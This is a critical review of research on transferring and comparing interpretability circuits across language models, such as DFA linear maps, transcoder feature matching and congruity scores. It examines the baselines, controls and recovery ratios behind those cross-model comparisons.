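Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, learn a linear map that predicts which components matter in a larger model from those that matter in a smaller one. Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA) doesn't need a known circuit in the target. Here is how it works from Llama-3 1B to Llama-3 3B:

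1. Score every attention head and MLP block in the source model for its importance to the task. The main results use a version of EAP-IG that scores components instead of edges. This gives a row vector s with 528 entries.
2. Multiply it by a matrix W to get a score for each of the target's 700 components: ŝ = sW. W has 528 × 700 = 369,600 entries, so every target score is a weighted sum of all the source scores.
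3. Turn each score into a mask value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, m_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŝ_j)).
4. Run the target on the corrupted prompt, but replace the output of each component j with a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, m_j · clean + (1 − m_j) · corrupted.
5. Compare the target's predictions with those on the clean prompt, and adjust W to reduce the loss.

The loss is

L = D(P_clean ‖ P_mixed) + λ · (average of all m_j)

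D is the KL divergence, which rewards masks that restore the clean predictions. Setting every m_j to 1 would trivially restore them, so the second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

As an invented example, suppose the source has two components with scores s = (2, 1), and W has the rows (1.5, −2, 0) and (0, 1, −3). The target's three scores are then (3, −3, −3), which give masks of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05. If the target's first component outputs 10 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, the mixture is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 = 9.7. A score of 0 would give a mask of 0.5, so W has to produce negative scores to switch components off.

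Once W is trained, a researcher can predict the target's scores for a new task from the source's scores alone. Training W still takes many runs of the target model, so DFA saves computing time only if the researcher reuses W for several tasks.

### What the scores mean

Shao and colleagues rank the target's components by predicted score and measure the faithfulness of circuits of increasing size. Their summary score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which Mueller and colleagues call CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio). The two largest of the benchmark's ten circuit sizes are 50% and 100% of the model, and straight lines join the measured points. If a ranking's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, its score is the area of the triangle under the last line, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Random rankings in the DFA experiments nearly always score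 0.25, so a score of 0.25 is effectively zero.

A method can get a CPR well above 0.25 without finding a small circuit. DFA scored 0.48 on multiple-choice questions from Llama-3 1B to 3B. A method could get that score by recovering none of the performance with 20% of the components and 57.5% of it with half of them.

The table shows the main results for this pair of models, with controls in the last four rows. "Direct attribution" means scoring the 3B model's components on the 3B model itself.

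| Ranking of the target's components | IOI | Multiple choice | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DFA, trained on the same task | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| DFA, trained on the other five tasks | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Scrambled: source scores shuffled | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
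| Permuted: columns of W shuffled | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Random: W untrained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Relative depth: fixed W linking layers at similar depths | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second row can't show that the two models' components correspond. If s is the source's score vector for a task and t is any set of target scores, then W = sᵀt / ‖s‖² maps s exactly to t. Training could therefore find the target's circuit from scratch and use s only as a constant. One matrix can do this for several tasks if their source score vectors are linearly independent. Correspondence therefore has to be tested on held-out tasks, as in the third row.

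DFA beats all four controls on all six held-out tasks. This is decent evidence that, for this pair of models, what W learned depends on which source components are important and which target components they map to.

But every held-out task except IOI is closely related to a task in the training set. Holding out addition leaves subtraction in the training set, and holding out one set of science questions leaves the other. The multiple-choice questions have no such direct counterpart, but they share the science questions' four-option format. On IOI, DFA scored 0.31, against 0.28 for scrambled scores.

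When the researchers replaced W with a more flexible map, a small two-layer neural network, the average CPR improved from 0.38 to 0.50 on the training tasks but worsened from 0.44 to 0.32 on held-out ones. This is what one would expect if the extra flexibility went into fitting individual tasks instead of finding a correspondence between the models.

### How well do the controls hold up?

The relative-depth control is weak because it seems to give every head in a target layer the same score. It therefore can't distinguish heads within a layer, and beating it shows only that matching whole layers is too coarse.

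The controls also don't show whether W mainly picks out general-purpose components. The work on task specificity found that circuits for unrelated tasks can share most of their components. If the same source components score highly on every task, W could learn to predict the same generally useful target components each time. Scrambling the source scores would disrupt this too, so that control can't rule it out. Testing the prediction on an unrelated task could, for example by giving W the source model's IOI scores and checking whether the predicted circuit also works well for addition.

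Results for other models are less favourable. Shao and colleagues' appendix contradicts their statement that DFA beats the simple baselines in all cases. Across six pairs of Llama and Qwen models and three ways of scoring components, scrambled scores beat DFA's best result in 13 of 99 comparisons. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen, they did so in seven of nine. The largest gap was from Qwen-2.5 0.5B to 3B with one scoring method, where scrambled scores reached 0.60 and DFA reached 0.36. From Qwen-2.5 1.5B to 3B, even an untrained W beat DFA on multiple-choice questions with the same scoring method, by 0.39 to 0.30. The relative-depth control is missing for all the Qwen pairs.

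The GPT-2 family provides the most direct test for IOI. Direct attribution in GPT-2 medium had a CPR of 1.42 (like faithfulness, CPR can exceed 1), so the component scores contain a usable circuit. DFA from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 when trained on IOI and 0.25 when trained on the other tasks, both no better than chance.

### Recovery ratios without a baseline

To summarise how much of the target's circuit DFA recovers, Shao and colleagues divide DFA's CPR by that of direct attribution. Since a useless ranking already scores about 0.25, this ratio gives credit for nothing. Subtracting the random score from both numbers gives a fairer figure:

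corrected recovery = (DFA − random) / (direct − random)

| Multiple-choice questions | Random | DFA (best) | Direct | Reported recovery | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
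| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

By the reported measure, a random ranking in Qwen-2.5 1.5B would recover 23% of the circuit, so DFA's 28% is only 5 percentage points better than chance. Even the corrected figures are slightly inflated, because "Best" is the highest CPR from up to three training set-ups, whereas direct attribution has only one result.

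The opposite problem occurs when direct attribution fails. On the 3B Llama model it scored 0.28 on IOI, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, so it barely beat random rankings or didn't beat them at all. DFA's reported recovery of 197% on addition and 192% on subtraction is therefore not meaningful, because the denominator after subtracting the baseline is 0.01 for addition and 0 for subtraction. On the three tasks where direct attribution worked, the held-out version of DFA beat it only on multiple choice, by 0.01.

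DFA's scores of about 0.5 on arithmetic still improve on 0.25. Shao and colleagues suggest that the source model gives a cleaner signal because attribution works better on small models than on large ones. But in their own results, direct attribution's average score rises with model size, from 0.31 on Llama-3 1B to 0.38 on 3B and 0.73 on 8B. (The table for the 1B model labels the method as edge attribution, so the 1B score may not be strictly comparable.) Another possible explanation is that DFA trains its masks on the target's behaviour with many components patched at once, while attribution estimates each component's effect separately.

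Scoring whole components may also make direct attribution look worse than necessary. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits made of whole components generally did poorly, because including a component includes all its outgoing edges. On arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, edge-level EAP-IG was almost perfect. A comparison with edge-level circuits would be a harder test for DFA.

### Matching features by their activations

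Another approach is to pair components that are active on the same inputs. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* for GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. The nodes in their circuits are features instead of heads. To get these features, they train transcoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a small number of active features, each ideally standing for one concept. After finding a circuit in each model, they match features whose activations correlate and compute the edge Jaccard, which they call the transfer coefficient.

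| Pair of models | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

These values would be remarkable if they were reliable, because repeated ACDC searches on the same 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model overlapped by only 0.385, though that comparison used different units and a different search method. But Uddin and colleagues describe the matching only as "feature alignment based on activation correlations". They don't give a minimum correlation or say whether two features can share a partner, how unmatched features count, or which inputs they used to compute the correlations. They also don't give the sizes of the GPT-2 and Pythia models they compared.

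The circuit sizes rule out the most natural reading of the reported Jaccard indices, which is that each feature has at most one partner in the other model. For modular arithmetic, the circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B, so under that reading the index can't exceed 3,412/8,923 = 0.38, but the reported value is 0.82. For factual questions, the limit is 4,891/9,234 = 0.53, and the reported value is 0.74.

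The values could be right if several features in the larger model can match one in the smaller. Many edges would then merge into one, bringing the two counts closer. But merging also raises the overlap expected by chance. The Llama-7B circuit has 198 features, and its 3,412 edges cover about 17% of all possible pairs, so even an arbitrary matching would reproduce a fair number of the edges. Uddin and colleagues do not report a chance level, the overlap between repeated searches or a comparison between different tasks.

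The ranking in the table is plausible, with more overlap within the Llama family than between families and more on arithmetic than on language tasks. Without the matching rule, though, nobody can tell how much of that ranking comes from the models. The circuits also leave out attention heads, which play a large part in working out what a pronoun refers to. The coefficients therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a mechanism two models share.

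### Training shared features for two models

Researchers who work on vision models have tried to avoid matching by training one set of features for two models at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) learned a single set of concepts that could reconstruct the activations of several models. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to circuits, using transcoders that span both the layers of a network and a pair of networks. Each feature has the same label in both models, so counting shared features is straightforward. For each pair of large vision models, a few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits for a class, such as "rabbit", gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features were in only one model's circuit. The researchers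 also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the second model further. This transfer is stronger evidence of similarity than the overlap, because joint training may encourage the two models' features to look alike. Training shared features for one trained and one untrained network would show how much overlap the method produces by itself.

### Comparing whole representations

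A researcher can also map one model's overall internal state to another's without matching individual components. In *Model Alignment Search*, Grant (2025) transfers activity between two networks in both directions and judges their similarity by how they then behave. An advantage of this method is that a poor mapping produces visibly wrong behaviour.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, measure how well a linear map can turn one model's representations into another's. Even models with the same mechanism won't match perfectly, so Sun and Toneva compare this similarity with the similarity between variants of a single model. They make the variants by altering components outside the model's circuit, which shouldn't change how the model does the task.

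Each round of the test checks whether two variants of model 1 are at least as similar to each other as one of them is to a variant of model 2, and records 1 if so and 0 if not. It then repeats the check with the models swapped and adds the two results. If the models share a mechanism, each check should come out as 1 about half the time, so the sum should average 1. If they don't, variants of one model should always be closer to each other, and the sum should be 2. The final score is

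congruity = 1 − |average sum − 1|

which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had built to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They used 100 models for each of six algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting models. The test can therefore distinguish these algorithms, but an intermediate score is hard to interpret.

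Sun and Toneva then applied it to IOI in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. They think this agrees with earlier circuit analyses, which found one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one throughout the Pythia family.

The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and the order of computation within a layer. Any of these could make representations less similar even if the mechanism were the same, and the permutation experiment doesn't test for that. Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation for the unexpectedly high congruity of two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. The test doesn't require pairing heads, but it does require a circuit for each model, because the variants are valid only if the altered components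 play no part in the task.

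## What have comparisons across models and families found?

Most published comparisons between models are manual. Researchers patch or disable attention heads in each model, work out what the important ones do, and describe how the models differ. Seth and colleagues came closest to an automated rerun across families but didn't compare the circuits they found. Tigges and colleagues combined automated search with tests of what the heads do, but only within the Pythia family. Some manual studies report the same circuit in very different models, while others report different circuits in similar ones. These findings seem to conflict partly because the studies compare different things.

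### The same task in English and Chinese

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, asked whether models handle IOI the same way in English and Chinese. They first tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, which scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones.

The researchers found the important heads with information flow routes, an automated method that measures how much each head contributes to the residual stream and needs no corrupted prompt. On 50 prompts per language, they counted how often each head's contribution passed a fixed threshold. The correlation between these frequencies was 0.72 for English and Chinese IOI, and 0.48 for English IOI and an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. The important heads therefore differed less between the two languages than between the two tasks.

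The 0.48 is a useful lower reference point, but the study has no upper one, such as the correlation between two samples of English IOI prompts. Language would hardly matter if that correlation were 0.75, but it would matter quite a lot if it were 0.95. Manual path patching also supported a shared circuit, since most of the same heads had the same roles in both languages.

These results come from a single model, so shared training could explain them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.5% of prompts, and CPM did so on 84.5%. They applied path patching and role tests by hand and found the main IOI roles in both models, from duplicate-token heads to name movers. They compared the circuits in a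 diagram and did not compute a similarity score.

They also found that where GPT-2 small has negative name movers, CPM has a copy-suppression head that lowers the score of the repeated name. CPM's head takes its input directly from the duplicate-token heads, whereas GPT-2's negative name movers take theirs from the S-inhibition heads, so the two circuits would still differ in a role graph if these heads had the same label.

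A similar difference exists within the GPT-2 family, so language probably isn't the cause. Merullo and colleagues traced IOI in GPT-2 medium and found a negative mover head, 19.1, that attends to the repeated name and lowers its score. It had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference, and it takes its input from mostly different heads than the ordinary name movers do. In this respect, GPT-2 medium is more like the Chinese model than like GPT-2 small.

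In the past-tense task, English verbs usually need an ending ("walk", "walked"), but Chinese verbs stay the same. Zhang and colleagues studied this task in Qwen2-0.5B-instruct, another multilingual model. They found a head that copies the verb in both languages and a second head that is often active only in English, where MLP blocks also help to produce the ending. The Chinese result is less certain because the model's top answer was right on only 26% of the Chinese prompts.

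### A model without attention heads

Mamba is a language-model architecture without attention heads. In each layer, a small convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and then a running state carries information from one token to the next. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, which has the same tokenizer and training text.

They first compared features, using sparse autoencoders (networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few active features). For every feature in Pythia, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. They then repeated the search with other partners:

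| Pythia-160M's features compared with features from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.806 |
| Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Random features | Very unlikely to exceed 0.196 |

The Mamba result falls 0.319 short of a perfect correlation. Retraining the autoencoders on the same model accounts for 0.194 of that gap, changing the model's random seed accounts for another 0.081, and changing the architecture accounts for only the remaining 0.044. Most circuit comparisons lack this kind of baseline for retraining and random seed.

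The change in architecture may reduce feature similarity somewhat more than the measured difference. Mamba-130M has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, with 24,576 features extracted from each layer, so every Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia. Having more possible matches raises the best correlation one can expect to find. The closest matches are also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, which two models with the same tokenizer would be expected to share.

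Similar features can still take part in different circuits, so Wang and colleagues also used manual path patching to trace induction in Mamba. In this task, the model must complete a sequence of the form A B … A with B. For the transformer side of the comparison, they relied on the established account, in which a previous-token head records A at B's position and an induction head uses that record to find B.

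In Mamba, corrupting the state in layer 17 lowered the score of B the most, with a weaker effect in layer 20 and little elsewhere. The researchers then corrupted the input to the layer 17 state at each position and found that the important information entered at the token after B, where the convolution had combined A and B. When the model reaches the second A, it retrieves B from the state.

Both models combine neighbouring tokens, store the result and look it up later, so at that level they use the same algorithm. They use different components to do this, and Mamba stores the information one token late. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at IOI and don't know why it occurs. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how similar the circuits are, so the figure of 0.681 applies only to features.

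### Where does a model compare two numbers?

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied six models on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". The corrupted prompt swaps the two numbers, which flips the answer between "Yes" and "No". All six models were right at least 98% of the time.

The researchers patched each head's output at the final token, then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. If the "Yes" and "No" prompts separate along the top two directions, the model has probably computed the answer by that layer.

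| Model | Top head | Its effect | Next head's effect | Ratio | Answers separate on entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3b | 24.5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 1.8 | Layer 25 of 36 |
| Qwen3-1.7b | 17.1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.1 | Layer 18 of 28 |
| Qwen3-4b | 22.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.0 | Layer 23 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 18.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.7 | Layer 19 of 28 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 15.4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 2.6 | Layer 13 of 32 |
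| Gemma2-9b-instruct | 25.8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1.2 | Layer 18 of 42 (partly) |

In the Qwen models, the answers separate just after the top head's layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In Llama and Gemma, they separate before the top head's layer, a little over 40% of the way through. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that a few heads produce the answer in Qwen, while in Llama and Gemma many components produce it together and the top heads only pass on an existing signal.

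The difference in timing is the better supported of these claims. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Qwen2.5-7b is almost as large as Llama3-8b and still separates the answers late. But the top two PCA components won't show the answer if it lies along a direction with little overall variation. Training a simple classifier on each layer's activations would be a more sensitive test.

The evidence that Llama distributes the computation across many heads is weak. Its top head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one, a bigger gap than in any Qwen model. Only Gemma clearly lacks a dominant head. The researchers still left both Llama and Gemma out of their path patching because they saw no well-defined set of heads to use as receivers, so nobody knows whether Llama's heads connect the way Qwen's do.

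The Qwen models are also less alike than the paper suggests. In Qwen2.5-3b, head 20.12 feeds both of the top heads, and Qwen3-1.7b has a similar arrangement. The strongest connection between heads had an effect of 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3b and 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7b, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7b and 0.02 in Qwen3-4b. The four models share late heads that carry the answer, but the branching structure behind those heads is well supported in only two of them.

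### Which heads does a task depend on?

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) challenges the idea of a universal circuit more directly. It covers three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 expert networks in a layer.

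Xu's method selects heads by where they attend, replaces their outputs with averages, and measures the drop in accuracy. It is not an automated circuit search. For IOI, name-mover candidates are heads that attend from the final token to the correct name, and S-inhibition candidates are heads that attend from the final token to the repeated name. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. In two rows, brackets show the average change from disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

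| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

The most damaging group of heads is the previous-token heads in Pythia, the S-inhibition candidates in OLMo and the name-mover candidates in OLMoE. Xu concludes that researchers can reuse the method on a new model but have to find the circuit again.

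The choice of score explains some of this disagreement. Disabling the S-inhibition candidates in OLMoE didn't lower its accuracy, but the logit difference between the two names fell from 3.95 to 0.95. All three models depend on these heads if we judge OLMoE by logit difference and the other two by accuracy. On that reading, the models differ in how much each role matters, which is a weaker claim than saying they have different roles.

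Selecting heads by attention alone is also a problem because negative name movers attend to the correct name too, so the name-mover group may include heads whose removal improves performance. Backup heads can also hide the importance of name movers, as they do in GPT-2 small, so Xu's test might have dismissed that model's name movers too.

Something similar may happen in Pythia 1B. Disabling the name-mover candidates alone did not hurt performance, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition candidates cut accuracy by 53 points and made the model slightly more likely to predict the wrong name than the right one. Tigges and colleagues, who used path patching instead, found that name movers and copy-suppression heads accounted for most of the direct effect on the output in Pythia models of this size range.

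The S-inhibition label is equally uncertain. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers. Xu describes the OLMo heads as directly lowering the score of the repeated name, which is closer to what head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium. Selecting heads by where they attend can't distinguish these two roles.

None of this explains the first row of results, where disabling previous-token heads almost destroys IOI performance in Pythia but slightly improves it in OLMo, under the same test and on the same prompts. The damage to Pythia isn't general, because disabling the same heads causes no loss on the greater-than task. In GPT-2 small's known circuit, previous-token heads act through induction heads, but disabling the induction heads in Pythia lowers its score by only 1 point. Pythia 1B may therefore use previous-token information through a route that GPT-2 small's circuit doesn't include.

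Xu also tested greater-than, continuing a sequence (such as the days of the week), and variable binding, where the model reads that two people live in different cities and must name the city of one. Xu reports that no two of the 12 combinations of model and task have the same most important group with a similar effect. But OLMo and OLMoE seem to agree on variable binding. Previous-token heads were the most important group in both, and disabling them lowered accuracy by 32 of 79 points in OLMo and 38 of 91 in OLMoE, or about 41% in each.

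The paper also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, since these heads ranked first on three of OLMoE's four tasks. On greater-than, however, they led the task's own heads by only 6.0 points to 4.6, and the order reverses under the logit difference. Only two clear cases remain, both in OLMoE, and one of them also occurs in OLMo.

One of Xu's reference results is hard to accept. GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, so Xu states that the model can't do IOI. But Zhang and colleagues measured 99.5%, in line with the original IOI study. The prompts or the scoring must differ in a way that affects the result.

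### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

Venkatesh attributes differences between families to grouped-query attention, which he argues concentrates a circuit in a few heads. His evidence comes from three Pythia models, which have ordinary attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which have grouped-query attention.

He measures concentration in two ways. The top-head score is the performance lost by disabling the most important head. Heads-to-80% is the number of heads he has to disable, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage. Both measures use ablation rather than circuit discovery, so they don't show how the heads connect.

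| Model | IOI: full model's logit difference | IOI: top-head score | IOI: heads-to-80% | Induction: heads-to-80% | Facts: heads-to-80%, own set | Facts: heads-to-80%, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.29 | 0.11 | 5 | >20 (can't do the task) | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.41 | 0.23 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.55 | 0.25 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
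| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

(For facts in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the paper's text says eight heads and its table says one.)

The top-head scores are four to eight times as high in the Qwen models as in the Pythia models of similar size, partly because the Qwen models mostly start with a larger logit difference. As a share of each model's starting logit difference, the scores are roughly two to five times as high in Qwen.

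The counts also aren't directly comparable, since each removal in Qwen affects six or seven query heads that share values. For induction, the six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B affect up to 36 query heads, compared with 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B, and the six in Qwen2.5-7B affect up to 42, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Counted this way, Qwen's induction circuits no longer look more concentrated. But counting every affected query head can overstate the size of Qwen's circuits, because some heads in each group may be irrelevant, so a fair count lies somewhere between the number of removals and the number of query heads affected. Disabling Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven would help settle whether Qwen's circuits are more concentrated.

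Factual recall provides the strongest evidence of a real difference. Disabling one head is enough to disrupt it in every Qwen model, while Pythia-1.4B needs 36 or 50 removals. But in the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for factual recall and IOI are both in layer 0. A component that is essential for two unrelated tasks may just be processing the input. Venkatesh found that disabling a random head in the middle layers did no damage, but this control doesn't show whether other parts of layer 0 are equally essential.

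Xu found that disabling five random heads in layer 0 of OLMo 1B lowered accuracy on the sequence task by an average of 57.5 points, from 80.5%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single removal disables half the query heads in layer 0, so a large drop in accuracy after that removal is not evidence of a circuit specific to the task.

Venkatesh also claims that circuits in models with grouped-query attention are more stable. He tested each model on two sets of facts: all those it answered correctly, and the easier ones that every model in its family answered correctly. The top heads were the same for both sets in Qwen but differed in the two larger Pythia models.

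However, the two sets are much more alike for Qwen. The shared facts make up 70% to 86% of the facts each Qwen model knows, but only 24% of those Pythia-6.9B knows. For Pythia-160M they make up 92%, and its count was the same on both sets. Stability therefore correlates with the overlap between sets at least as well as with the type of attention. Testing every model on sets with the same overlap would separate the two explanations.

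Even without these problems, comparing two families couldn't show that grouped-query attention is the cause, because every other difference between them fits the results equally well. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer, training recipe, MLP blocks and the order of computation within each layer, and Venkatesh used different prompt formats for the factual questions.

Llama 3 and Gemma 2 also use grouped-query attention, yet Gemma had no dominant head when it compared numbers. This suggests that grouped-query attention doesn't always produce a concentrated circuit, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because patching single heads is a different test. A proper test would require training two models that differ only in the type of attention.

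### Comparing roles instead of locations

The studies describe circuits at different levels, and only one of them reports how much its results vary when the measurement is repeated.

| Study | Models | Method | What it compares | Repeat baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, CPM | Manual path patching | Roles and connections | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, Mamba-130M | Autoencoders, then manual path patching | Features, then steps of the algorithm | For features only |
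| Bhardia and colleagues | Four Qwen models, Llama, Gemma | Manual patching and PCA | Strength of top heads, depth of the signal | None |
| Xu | Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, OLMoE | Attention patterns and ablation | Importance of each role | None |
| Venkatesh | Three Pythia, three Qwen2.5 | Greedy ablation | Number of important heads | None |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 medium, Large and XL | Manual path patching | Heads and roles for two tasks | None |

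Studies tend to report similarity when they compare roles or steps, and differences when they compare the position, number or importance of heads. Merullo and colleagues found both in the same data when they checked larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Large, their top-ten lists for IOI and Colored Objects shared five heads, all mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the lists shared no heads, but half of the ten IOI heads had the same role on both tasks.

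This removes only part of the disagreement. The other five heads didn't show a matching role, and even the five that did weren't among the most important heads for Colored Objects. The cutoff of ten also matters, because ten is under 1% of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, whereas the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium came from the top 2% at each stage. The check compares two tasks within each model, so it doesn't directly test whether Large and XL do IOI in the same way.

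Comparing roles removes most of the differences between GPT-2 small and CPM, and between induction in transformers and in Mamba. It doesn't remove CPM's direct connection from duplicate-token heads to copy suppression, or Mamba's one-token delay. Two larger differences also remain: previous-token heads have opposite effects on IOI in Pythia and OLMo, and the answer appears earlier when Llama and Gemma compare numbers. In both cases the researchers used the same test on every model.

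Differences of degree are harder to judge without repeated measurements. Gemma's top two heads have effects of 0.083 and 0.070, so a new sample of prompts could easily reverse their order. The 0.72 correlation between English and Chinese IOI and the small lead of previous-token heads on greater-than in OLMoE could also easily change. Redrawing the prompts several times for each model would show which of these results are stable.

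A difference between two models may come from their families or only from one training run, and testing new prompts wouldn't show which. Xu tested one trained copy of each model, and notes that earlier work found induction heads in different places in six small models that differed only in their random seed. It is unknown whether the most important role also changes with the seed in models as large as Xu's. If Pythia 1B retrained with a different seed relied on S-inhibition heads as OLMo does, the largest difference in Xu's study would not be due to architecture or training data.
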